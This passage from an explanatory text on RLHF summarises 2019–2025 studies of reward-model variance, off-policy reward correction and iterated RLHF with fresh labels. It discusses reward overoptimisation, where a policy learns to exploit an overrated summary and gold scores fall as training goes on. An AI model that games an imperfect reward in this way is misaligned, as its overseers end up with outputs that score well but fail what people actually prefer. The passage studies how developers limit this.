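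### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Even correct scores can be hard to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across a policy's completions for the same prompt.

Suppose a policy writes completion B half the time and a worse completion, A, the other half. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.505 and 0.495. Both rank the pair correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. Reinforcement learning changes a completion's probability in proportion to how far its score is from the average. With the second model, the differences are so small that the policy hardly changes.

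Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. The variances in the example are 0.16 and 0.000025, so the lower bound on training time is about 19 times larger with the second model. They also prove, for policies with a separate parameter for every completion, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly all pairs wrongly. This can happen because training depends on which completions the policy writes, whereas accuracy can count every pair equally.

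Multiplying the second model's scores by 80 would fix the example, so Razin and colleagues normalised the scores in their experiments. Even with normalised scores, a reward model can give widely varying scores to text in general but nearly equal scores to one policy's completions, so it may train one policy quickly and another slowly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

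Stretching scores of 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.9 and 0.1 adds no information about what people prefer, but it speeds up training, so the learner benefits from the form of its data. Higher variance is harmful when the reward model separates C from the other summaries because it overrates C, since the policy then learns the mistake faster.

### Fresh labels or the old model's scores

After training has changed the policy, developers can score its new samples with the old reward model or ask people to judge them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a method that samples from the current policy, generates labels for the samples without any new outside judgement, and retrains the reward model on them. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, its summaries beat the reference summaries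 in 57.1% of comparisons, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The results varied too much between runs to show that the extra labels did harm, but they helped in only one of four combinations of model and task.

Their own method keeps the original labels, adds no new ones, and gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. It reached 73.6%. Most of the gain probably didn't come from the weights, which they flattened so heavily that a pair e^100 times less likely than before would still count about 90% as much. In a separate single run, PPO won 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty to a more recent policy, without retraining the reward model, was enough to reach 67.5%.

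*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts a reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO, and reports faster training and better results on the true reward. Unlabelled samples can thus help a reward model apply what it learned from existing labels to new text, but if those labels don't determine the correct score, the samples can't correct it without an added assumption.

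Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured what fresh labels add. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against a much smaller reward model, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model instead of people to provide the preference labels. In each of four rounds, they had the gold model label new samples from the latest policy for 1,000 prompts, fitted a new reward model, and retrained the policy from its original starting point.

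In the first round, where the reward model had seen only the starting policy's answers, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences. This held when the last reward model learned only from the latest batch, which was no larger than the first, so where the labels came from mattered, not just how many there were. Training on all four batches together worked best.

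Wolf and colleagues didn't run a version in which the old reward model labelled the same new samples. The first round is a reasonable stand-in, since a model fitted to the old model's labels would at best reproduce the old model.

Improvements became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained. Gao and colleagues had used their formula to predict diminishing returns. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with new labels before each stage, the gold score ends up b · d · log k higher than with a single stage. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69bd, while going from three to four adds 0.29bd. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

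Some policies also couldn't recover from earlier over-optimization, even with fresh labels. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead of starting again, its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds.

The benefit of collecting new judgements from real people depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) collected human judgements of the policy's samples throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. This was important for summarisation but not for simpler tasks about writing style.

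Developers can combine fresh labels with labels from a reward model. *D2PO* (2024) uses fresh labels to keep a reward model up to date, then uses that model to label more samples. On a task called Word Collector, this method reached a score of about 35 with 100 fresh labels, while training the policy directly on fresh labels took 300. The reward model's labels reduced the number of fresh labels needed, as long as fresh labels kept correcting the reward model.

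In the beach example, suppose developers think C is equally likely to deserve its score of 5 or a score of −3. Another score from the old reward model gives them 0 bits about which is true, while one person's choice between C and A gives about 0.83 bits. Samples from the trained policy don't show which score is right, but they make it more likely that someone will be asked to compare C with another summary. About 137 of 1,000 random pairs from the policy trained with β = 1 would include that comparison, versus about 2 of 1,000 from the reference policy.
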